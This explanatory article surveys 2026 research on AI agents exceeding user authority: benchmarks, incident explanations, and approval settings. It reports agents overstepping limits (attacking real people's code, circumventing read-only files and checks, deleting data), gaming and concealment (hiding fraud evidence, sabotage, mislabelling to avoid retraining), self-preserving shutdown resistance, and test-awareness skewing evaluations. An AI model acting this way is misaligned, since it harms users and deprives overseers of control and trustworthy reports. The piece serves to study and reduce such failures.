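AISI's own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), compared what a model says with what it does. The researchers summarised the record up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They then added facts to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Some copies of the model continued the task against simulated responses, and others answered questions about it.

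With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit order clearly prevented far more attacks than the 16 facts had. The model occasionally disregarded an instruction that was in the summary, whereas in Yue's case a summary may have dropped the instruction. The researchers note that operators would normally put such an order in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might carry more weight.

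Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. A human programmer who uses that agent would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

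Other companies' models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in only three models, all Anthropic's.

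The exception among the seven was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic credits changes in training for such improvements, but AISI suspects that Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it recognised more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also notes. If AISI is right, the low rate partly measures how well the model spots a test, and it could behave worse outside one. Newer models do not always behave better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations AISI ran before the model's release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

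A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can therefore distort a test in either direction. The model may attack more freely if it believes the target is fake, or hold back if it suspects its behaviour is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has correctly identified the simulation, because in July Mythos 5 gave the same justification, that the situation was simulated, when its target was a real person.

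## How often agents exceed their authority in controlled experiments

Anthropic's replays measured how often a model would repeat one known mistake. To measure how often agents overstep across many kinds of request, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to several agents under the same conditions. Three benchmarks published in 2026 count actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Their overall violation rates range from about one in ten runs to one in five, but they define a violation differently, and the rate depends as much on the definition as on the agent.

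### What counts as a violation, and who decides

Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench in October. They built it by varying their 44 real cases into 286 tasks in ten settings, such as travel, finance and healthcare. For each task they wrote down in advance the request, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would exceed it. For a request like Emily's, the excessive actions would include deleting a message. Every task could be finished using only permitted actions. They ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

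Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the record of each run and decided whether any listed action had occurred. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 97. In one disputed run, the user asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city and the ticket tier. The person thought this exceeded the request, but the model did not count it because the listed violation was sending the user's entire records. The method does not count excessive actions that nobody thought to list, so it probably misses some.

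OverEager-Gen, published in May, covers only programming agents. Qu and colleagues assembled 500 scenarios containing traps, such as an old settings file that holds the only copy of the credentials. They kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent set off more of its traps than a scripted careful one. Fixed rules, not a model, check the record of each run for forbidden commands and altered files. People who re-judged 50 runs upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario.

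The third benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is also from May and largely by the same team. It again uses fixed rules, but counts a violation if the agent sets off a trap or adds or deletes any file without being asked, so leaving a harmless file of notes in the folder is enough.

| | AuthorizationBench | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 286, in ten settings | 500 programming scenarios | 1,000 programming scenarios to draw from |
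| Runs | 6,864 | About 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Violation | An action on the task's list | A trap set for the scenario | A trap, or any file added or deleted unasked |
| Who decides | A language model | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| Overall rate | 19.2% | 10.8% | 19.51% |
| Lowest and highest configuration | 10.5% and 26.6% | 0.2% and 27.7% | 4.8% and 57.2% |

The 19.2% and 19.51% figures are close only by coincidence, because the SNARE figure comes from a deliberate search for weak spots. The researchers combined 24 kinds of overstep with five levels of permission, from an explicit yes through silence to an explicit no, and kept the 1,000 scenarios that passed their checks. They then ran each of 20 harness-model pairings 500 times, in rounds of ten. After each round, the software updated its estimate of which combinations most often led that pairing to overstep, and favoured those combinations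 in the next round. Each kind of overstep still got at least 15 runs.

The software also altered every scenario to add pressure. It might insert "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes", suggest that the request came from the chief technology officer, or leave a file containing a cloud access key where the agent would find it. One of the added phrases, "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably widens what the user has authorised, so a deletion that follows it may not be a violation.

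The search seems to have mattered less than the rule about files. The agents did not overstep more often in later rounds, partly because 360 of the 500 runs went to meeting the minimum for each kind of overstep. In the 16 plotted pairings, the traps alone caught an average of only 1.6% to 6.5% of runs at any stage. Added and deleted files therefore probably account for most of the 19.51%. Only some of those changes would have annoyed a user, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not distinguish them from the rest.

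### Success, effort and asking first

AuthorizationBench is the best source on which factors accompany overstepping, because it ran every task in all 24 configurations. The lowest rate of overstepping was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. The highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at high effort in the same harness.

The agents finished 92.2% of runs, and they overstepped their authority about as often in those runs (19.1%) as in the runs they did not finish (19.7%). Across the 24 configurations, completion and overstepping were uncorrelated, so operators cannot judge this risk from an agent's success rate.

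Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in November in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Among the 13 models they tested, the more capable ones overstepped more, at rates of 43% to 61% for the strongest group. The choice of models probably explains the difference. All four of Zhang and colleagues' models finished at least 83% of their tasks, whereas Cao and colleagues' weakest finished 27% and overstepped in only 3% of runs, largely because it did so little. Among models that can do the work, the link between capability and overstepping also weakens in Cao and colleagues' data. Five models of the Qwen family each finished between 90% and 93% of tasks but overstepped at rates of 43% to 61%, and the largest of the five had the lowest rate.

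Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting, made almost no difference overall. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning might help a model notice a limit, but it might also help it think of more things to do.

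In 118 of the 286 tasks, the researchers planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. Obeying one is not an unrequested action, so the 19.2% covers two problems. However, the planted instructions do not seem to have inflated it. In 87 pairs of tasks, the researchers kept the scenario the same and replaced the malicious instruction with an ordinary pressure, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden shortcut, or an expired instruction that still looks current. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% under attack.

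The gap may exist because developers train models to resist planted commands, while an awkward procedure gives a model no comparable reason for suspicion. Ordinary pressure is not necessarily the greater danger, because an attacker chooses the most damaging action, whereas an agent taking a shortcut may do no damage. But the agents were not reliably more careful when the stakes were higher. In 91 pairs that differed only in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, the overstep rate was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

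Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. The simulated user replied at once and refused every proposal outside the authorised scope, whereas real users are slower and some approve things without reading them. Agents may also ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to spot, so the figures do not prove that asking prevented the oversteps.

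Agents also often contacted the user too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, its first message came after its first overstep.

Oversteps also clustered in particular combinations of task and configuration. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had carried an independent 19% chance of an overstep, about 47% of the combinations would have had at least one overstep in three runs, but only 24.3% did. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in the three models that overstepped most. When one of these models overstepped on a task at least once, it did so in 83% to 86% of its attempts at that task on average. An operator can therefore learn a good deal by rehearsing a recurring job a few times, provided the test conditions resemble the real ones, which was not true of Yue's small test inbox.

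### Stating the limit

While building OverEager-Gen, Qu and colleagues noticed that the wording of their requests was affecting the results. To measure this effect, they wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios. One included a passage headed "Scope of consent" that stated what the agent was allowed to do. The other omitted the passage but was otherwise identical, including the files in the folder.

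Claude Code running Z.ai's GLM-4.6 overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without the passage and in none with it. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers used a test for paired data, which ignores the 63 scenarios where both versions gave the same result. If the passage had no effect, each of the other 13 scenarios would be equally likely to favor either version. The probability that all 13 would favor the same version, whichever version that was, is 2 in 8,192, or about 0.00024.

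The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it is not limited to GLM-4.6. Removing the passage also raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9% (three scenarios) to 15.8% (twelve scenarios).

The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. When they repeated the test of another model without the passage, its rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also vary four other features, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limit and 11.8% of those that stated one explicitly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

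Qu and colleagues point out to other researchers that a benchmark with limits written into every request measures how well agents follow a stated rule, but reveals little about whether they can infer one. Users can write the limits into their requests, and two other experiments support doing so. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) examines a milder excess, needless defensive work by programming agents, such as more rounds of testing than the job requires. When the researchers removed a stated bound from the request, the excess increased in all eight configurations, by up to 68.7 percentage points.

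Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real programming sessions partway and had a model play the user for up to three more exchanges. This gave the agents a realistic history, and they almost never remarked that they might be in a test. In one situation, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. With no rule about such files, the three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. The researchers then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the protection entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did so in 13 sessions. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it needed to work around it.

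The high rate without the rule is partly open to interpretation, because a programmer may see a read-only file as a fault to repair. That doubt doesn't apply to the 13 sessions with the rule. The written rule prevented most violations but not all, as did Lemkin's repeated warnings to Replit's agent.

### Agents that run freely and agents that ask to continue

In OverEager-Gen, the harness made a bigger difference than the model. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which Qu and colleagues class as permissive, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of scenarios, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source harness that they class as one that asks to continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, and the researchers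 had switched off approval prompts in all the products, so neither doing less work nor human intervention explains its lower rate. The gap must come from how each harness instructs the model and when it hands back control.

SNARE reversed the ranking, with OpenHands overstepping in 36.2% of runs on average, against 11.2% to 16.1% for the other three harnesses. Its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.1% to 42.8%. The new rule about added and deleted files is probably the main reason, because the traps alone had rarely caught OpenHands. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands was about level with the two other harnesses, at 18.1% against 19.6% and 19.7%. OpenHands thus came out best, worst and average in three benchmarks within six months. Anyone choosing a harness from a single ranking would be relying mostly on that benchmark's definition of a violation.

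The same model can overstep at different rates in different benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1% of runs in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, twice its highest rate in OverEager-Gen. A typical task in Cao and colleagues' benchmark contains six separate opportunities to overstep, and they count reading information that the task did not require, such as opening a manager's mailbox to improve an email draft. Comparisons within one benchmark, where only one thing changes between two sets of runs, are more trustworthy than the overall percentages.

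### From a benchmark rate to a field rate

No benchmark measures the field rate, the share of ordinary tasks in which agents overstep. Zhang and colleagues built a pressure to overstep into each of their test tasks, and most real tasks probably contain no such pressure. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but that would be true only if the user's tasks resembled those in the study.

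How often agents overstep in ordinary use depends on how often their tasks contain such a temptation. Suppose agents give in 19.2% of the time, as in the benchmark. If one ordinary task in 1,000 contains a temptation, they would overstep in about one task in 5,200. If one in ten does, they would overstep in about one in 52. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Even at the lower rate, a company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day would see about 19 oversteps daily.

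The calculation also treats all temptations as equal, but agents give in to some far more often than others. In Lim and Neo's experiment, agents used a colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100 and got around a read-only file in about 90. The average rate in real work would depend on how often each situation arises. SNARE and the paper by Cao and colleagues both state that their rates come from tests designed to draw out the behaviour and are not estimates of how common it is.

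A benchmark can also miss oversteps that happen in practice. AuthorizationBench limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short to show the kind of failure Yue suspected, in which an agent loses an instruction during a long session.

Incident databases can't show how often agents exceed their authority in real use either, because nobody knows how many tasks went well, as with the Replit and PocketOS cases. Twenty reported deletions would be far more worrying in a thousand sessions than in a billion. If reports double in a year, that could mean that agents got worse, that twice as many were in use, or that more journalists were looking for stories.

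Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a model search logs of 20,574 real programming sessions for moments when the developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. This comes to about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions.

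That is far more frequent than one task in 5,200, even allowing for sessions that include several tasks. The two figures measure different things, since most of the developers' complaints concerned small matters. Over 90% of the episodes wasted effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. The count also leaves out oversteps that developers missed or corrected without comment, so it is too low in that respect. The developers had all made their session logs public and may not be typical.

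Anthropic and OpenAI could produce a better estimate from their monitoring of internal use, which does not depend on complaints, but they keep the data private. Lim and Neo point out that many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such monitoring.

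## Error or initiative: how the incidents have been explained

Benchmarks measure how often agents overstep, but not why. An agent that deletes a database may have lost track of its instructions or knowingly ignored them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating such cases, calls an incident a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and proceeded anyway. The difference affects the remedy. According to the post, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until the user approves them should stop a confused agent, but an agent that breaks rules deliberately will get around it.

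### Four explanations and their tests

The incidents have four main explanations: the model lost or misread an instruction, interpreted the task too broadly, pursued the task regardless of the consequences, or had a goal of its own. Investigators can test these explanations by repeating a run many times and changing the wording of the prompt. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an account of several such investigations, calls careful changes to the prompt or the setting by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive.

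| Explanation | If the run is repeated unchanged | If the wording changes | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or misread instruction | The agent oversteps only when the instruction drops out or the model misreads it | Restating the instruction just before the action prevents it | Yue's inbox |
| Too-generous reading | The agent oversteps in much the same way most times | One sentence stating the limit prevents it | Fowler's eggs |
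| Task at any cost | The agent oversteps when the permitted route fails, and rarely otherwise | Facts about harm change little, but permission to stop and report helps | The Medicare intrusion |
| Goal of the model's own | The agent oversteps even when the task doesn't require it | The behaviour survives clear limits and varies with what that goal stands to gain or lose | MJ Rathbun's attack |

Yue believed her agent had lost the instruction to wait. If so, it should keep deleting when replayed from OpenClaw's saved summary, but stop when the instruction is added to that summary. If it kept deleting in both replays, the cause would be something else, perhaps a leftover instruction to be proactive.

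An agent that reads a request too generously fills a gap in it with something the user never said. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes an unclear instruction as a request to pay the user's overdue tickets. Operator may have similarly taken Fowler's request for eggs "I can have delivered" as a request to buy them. If so, rerunning the request as "tell me the cheapest price, but don't order" should end the purchases. But a misreading would not explain why Operator bought the eggs without asking first, as it was supposed to do before any purchase. OpenAI's own test had shown that it sometimes skipped that step.

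The Medicare intrusion looks most like an agent pursuing its task by any means. Nobody has reported that the agent lost an instruction, and a question about public spending hardly implies permission to get around a website's refusals. Rerunning the task on a practice website that refuses requests, and telling the agent in half the runs that a refusal is an acceptable answer, would settle the question. Anthropic's replays of its security tests also support this explanation, though they used different models. In those replays, permission to stop changed behaviour more than evidence that a target was real did.

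The wording of a prompt can also add to the pressure. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompt did not stress the importance of the goal. The team noted that companies' real prompts almost never contain such language. But Song, whose team studied models that protect other models from shutdown, told Fortune that the models interfered even though the team's prompts had not stressed the goal.

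The most alarming explanation, and the hardest to establish, is that the model had a goal of its own. MJ Rathbun's log includes a plan to build a case for "AI contributor rights", which looks like evidence of such a goal, but the agent's personality file could have supplied it. If the goal were the model's own, it should also appear when the personality file is bland and when attacking somebody doesn't help with the assigned job. The operator deleted the original machine, so this could only be tested on a reconstruction.

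These tests do not separate the explanations perfectly. A clear ban should stop an agent that has interpreted its task too broadly, but it also stopped Opus 4.7, which had recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway. A lower rate of harm after a change of wording can also mislead. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, point out that a low rate may come from refusals or from responses that never reach a resolution.

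*If we had a misalignment warning shot* examines a small case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, which blocked the save. The prompt did not allow the model to bypass the check, but it did so in 13% of runs instead of fixing all the errors. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

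The model used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised leaving the errors alone when the investigators described the situation as somebody else's, which suggests it did not sincerely think that was the right choice. To test for concealment, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrower review after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it. A preference for less work is a goal that no user set, so even the fourth explanation need not involve anything sinister.

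### Why a confession proves little

Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked". An agent writes such an explanation afterward, to fit the commands and results already in the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces explanations of its behavior the same way it produces other output, without information about how it reached the earlier decision. Another model given Lemkin's conversation as its own could probably have written the same confession. People often blame panic for hasty commands, so a model trained on human writing would be likely to use the word.

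Human explanations have a similar weakness. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' explanations with confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for their actions. It also cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, in which healthy people gave plausible but incorrect reasons for preferring one item to another. A company investigating an employee's mistake would therefore check the employee's account against other records, and an agent's account needs at least as much checking.

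The wording of a question can also shape the answer. An angry user who asks "why did you ignore me?" supplies part of the agent's confession, and Yue apparently did this.

An agent can even use a confession as a tactic. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an AI experiment it had objected to. When its fictional supervisor found out, the model's reasoning included the plan "Confess and appeal to her morality." The admission was true, but the model wanted it to trigger an investigation that would stop the project, which was also the aim of the sabotage.

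It can be hard to tell from an agent's record which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of agent failures, the best method for identifying that step was right only about 14% of the time. It recommends changing a step, running the agent again and seeing whether the outcome changes. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) separates plain mistakes from unsafe behaviour by checking whether the agent planned the harm in its reasoning. This is reasonable for a first sorting, but it would have classed Mythos 5's actions as mistakes, because its reasoning repeatedly described its targets as simulated.

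Tools that read a model's internal activity have not solved the problem either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviours from real transcripts, edited the prompts and sampled 30 responses to each version. Other models then predicted which edits would change the behaviour, and those that could use the tools did no better than those that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding errors, so the tools might do better on deception. But investigators often use them after the model has acted, and a model's internal record of a past deception may look very different from an intention to deceive.

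Confessions are still useful as a source of hypotheses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people predicted a model's behavior in related cases better after reading its explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate about which parts of a text had determined their decisions, but it warns against treating their accounts as direct access to their reasoning. Replit's agent wrote that it had acted because the database appeared empty. Replit could test that by replaying the session with a database that plainly contained records. If the agent still ran the command, the confession would be wrong about the cause.

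### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Lemkin, Yue and Crane each saw their agent fail once, and a single failure cannot show whether the agent would do the same thing again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use repeated runs to split a model's errors into bias, the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour, and variance, the spread of individual runs around that average. The error equals the bias squared plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

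Suppose two agents each tidy a folder ten times and must keep five of its files. Each agent wrongly deletes one of the five in every run. Agent A always deletes the same settings file, while Agent B deletes each of the five files in two of the ten runs. A kept file scores 1 and a deleted file scores 0, so the correct score for every file is 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per file | 0 for the settings file, 1 for the others | 0.8 for every file |
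| Bias squared, averaged over the files | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Variance, averaged over the files | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share from variance | 0% | 80% |

A benchmark that counted deletions would rate the agents equally. But one rule about settings files might stop Agent A's deletions, while Agent B would still delete other things. Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks in a similar way, recording which tests the model's code passed in each run.

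They also used questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the scattered share of its errors, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were more scattered, though that trend was noisy.

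Averaging several answers reduced the scatter, but it cannot undo an agent's action, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

Their method requires a known correct answer, which open-ended jobs lack. They also assume that training rewarded roughly the right thing, and warn that consistent error could dominate if it did not. A grader that scores only the missing figure breaks this assumption, because it teaches an agent to get around refusals.

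The measure also depends on how often an action occurs. For a single yes-or-no action that the agent should never take, the share from variance is one minus the rate. A model that broke into a system in 5% of runs would score as 95% scattered, even if each break-in was deliberate. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the models with the most oversteps usually overstepped again when they repeated the same task, so their oversteps look more like Agent A's than Agent B's.

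A forum user called RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the study mixes a narrow technical sense of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible, so the variation may come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the study's measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

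The authors accepted some of this and revised their blog post about the study. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still defended the measure, arguing that patterns measured in today's models predict future failures better than thought experiments do. The finding about length is the most useful for understanding the incidents, since it is another reason to expect trouble in long sessions such as Lemkin's and Yue's.

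### The case studies of summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures by placing 14 models from six companies in simulated jobs. They distinguish harmful compliance, in which the model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. Only agentic misalignment resembles an unrequested action.

In a simulated fraud scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, an invented founder who was closing a company and had paid himself $35,000. In 13 of 20 runs, it altered or created records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In another run, it recognised the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice. In a third case, it warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he had told it to stop. A single transcript would therefore have given a false picture of how the model behaves.

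The labelling experiment is better evidence of a goal that nobody in the task had set. A model had to read transcripts in which another model refused its operator's instructions, and label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use non-compliant examples to train such behaviour away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When told that they would use the compliant examples this way, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. Misreading the transcripts would not explain the difference, because the transcripts were the same in both cases.

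A stricter definition of compliance removed most of the wrong labels, partly because some models then declined to label the transcripts. When the models had an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects on which Claude models tend to take a moral position, so the result does not show that other companies' models are immune.

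All the scenarios were constructed, and the researchers revised them to bring out failures. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "you can definitely set up these scenarios so that they have a particular outcome". He also thought Anthropic had an incentive to present language models as dangerous. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that conflicting instructions in a test can produce the behaviour under study.

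The samples are also small. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the AI experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In 12 of the 20, its output included a remark that the situation might be a test. Ten other models never hid any interference, but zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. These results show that a behaviour can recur in a given model, but not how common it is in offices.

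### The sceptics and the reply

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit deletion and Operator's egg purchase as failures of reliability. The Princeton team tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. An agent scored 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeded in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeded in four, and 0.04 if it succeeded in three. Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

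This supports the more ordinary explanations. If rephrasing a request can change whether an agent succeeds, it can presumably also change whether the agent oversteps, even if it has no motive to. But the study used two benchmarks with one harness each, and it did not examine whether a model's values match its users'. Nobody has run Lemkin's session five times, so attributing the deletion to unreliability is as much an assumption as calling it deliberate.

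The most pointed criticism came a year earlier from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took it as evidence of language. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

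Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and words such as "pretending" that assume a motive. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only repeated calls can show which. The same problem applies to every incident known from a single run. They also compare a model to an actor, whose violence on stage does not predict violence at home. This comparison fits Rathbun, an agent with a written character.

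Their criticism applies less well to the best experiments of 2026. The institute's own study of Mythos 5 and the labelling experiment both have the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

The sceptics' strongest experimental support comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which examined models that resisted a shutdown order while working through maths problems. The resistance disappeared once the instructions stated that the order took priority over the problems. Google DeepMind concluded that the setting showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

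A commenter replied that this misses the danger, because an agent can work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, and act on that, without caring about survival. A clear order may outweigh this reasoning in one case without preventing it in the next. The Medicare agent's actions can be explained without any hidden desire, since it had a question to answer and was refused. A more capable agent would have more ways around a refusal.

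This reply also applies to some findings that sound reassuring. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive actions to finish tasks because an overzealous drive to meet the user's goals outweighed the risks. Calling this benign is generous, because if the model recognised that the user would object and went ahead, it meets the post's own definition of misalignment, even if it was trying to help.

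Explicit instructions help prevent this kind of overreach, but users would have to foresee each case. Some models also break those instructions, as Kimi K3 sometimes did with read-only files to finish its assigned task.

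## Autonomy settings and the question of who is responsible

Users can restrain an agent with written instructions or with an autonomy setting, a product option that determines which actions need the user's approval. Anthropic says the harness enforces the permission rules in Claude Code, so a setting there is a firmer limit than a written instruction like Lemkin's code freeze. Settings also affect the dispute over blame, because a company whose agent has done damage can point out that the user chose the setting.

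### From approving everything to approving nothing

Coding and browsing agents offer much the same range of settings under different names. The table compares four of them, using Anthropic's *Permission modes* for Claude Code, Cursor's *Run Modes*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* for Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser.

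| Who approves | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for nearly every action | Manual | Allowlist, left empty | "Untrusted" policy, which runs only known-safe reading unasked | Manually approve |
| The user, in advance, for some kinds of action | Accept edits, or rules for particular commands | Allowlist | Auto, which works freely inside the project folder | Always allow a chosen site |
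| A second model | Auto | Auto-review | Auto-review | Automatically approve |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Run Everything | Full access | Skip all approvals |

Codex combines approvals with a sandbox that limits what a command can reach. By default the sandbox blocks network access, so an agent inside it would have had to ask for approval before sending a deletion command to Railway.

Under automatic review, a second model judges each risky action before it runs. In Claude Code, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own comments, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A blocked agent keeps working and looks for a safer way to do the job, but is instructed not to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study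 of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for alternatives after a denial. Letting them do so saves time, but it relies on the agent's judgement, which failed in the Medicare intrusion.

ChatGPT's cloud browser has separate controls for websites and for actions. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a user who allows every site should still be asked to confirm important actions. Claude in Chrome has a list of things it must never do in any mode, including permanently deleting emails and making purchases. Following that list would have prevented an agent from buying Fowler's eggs.

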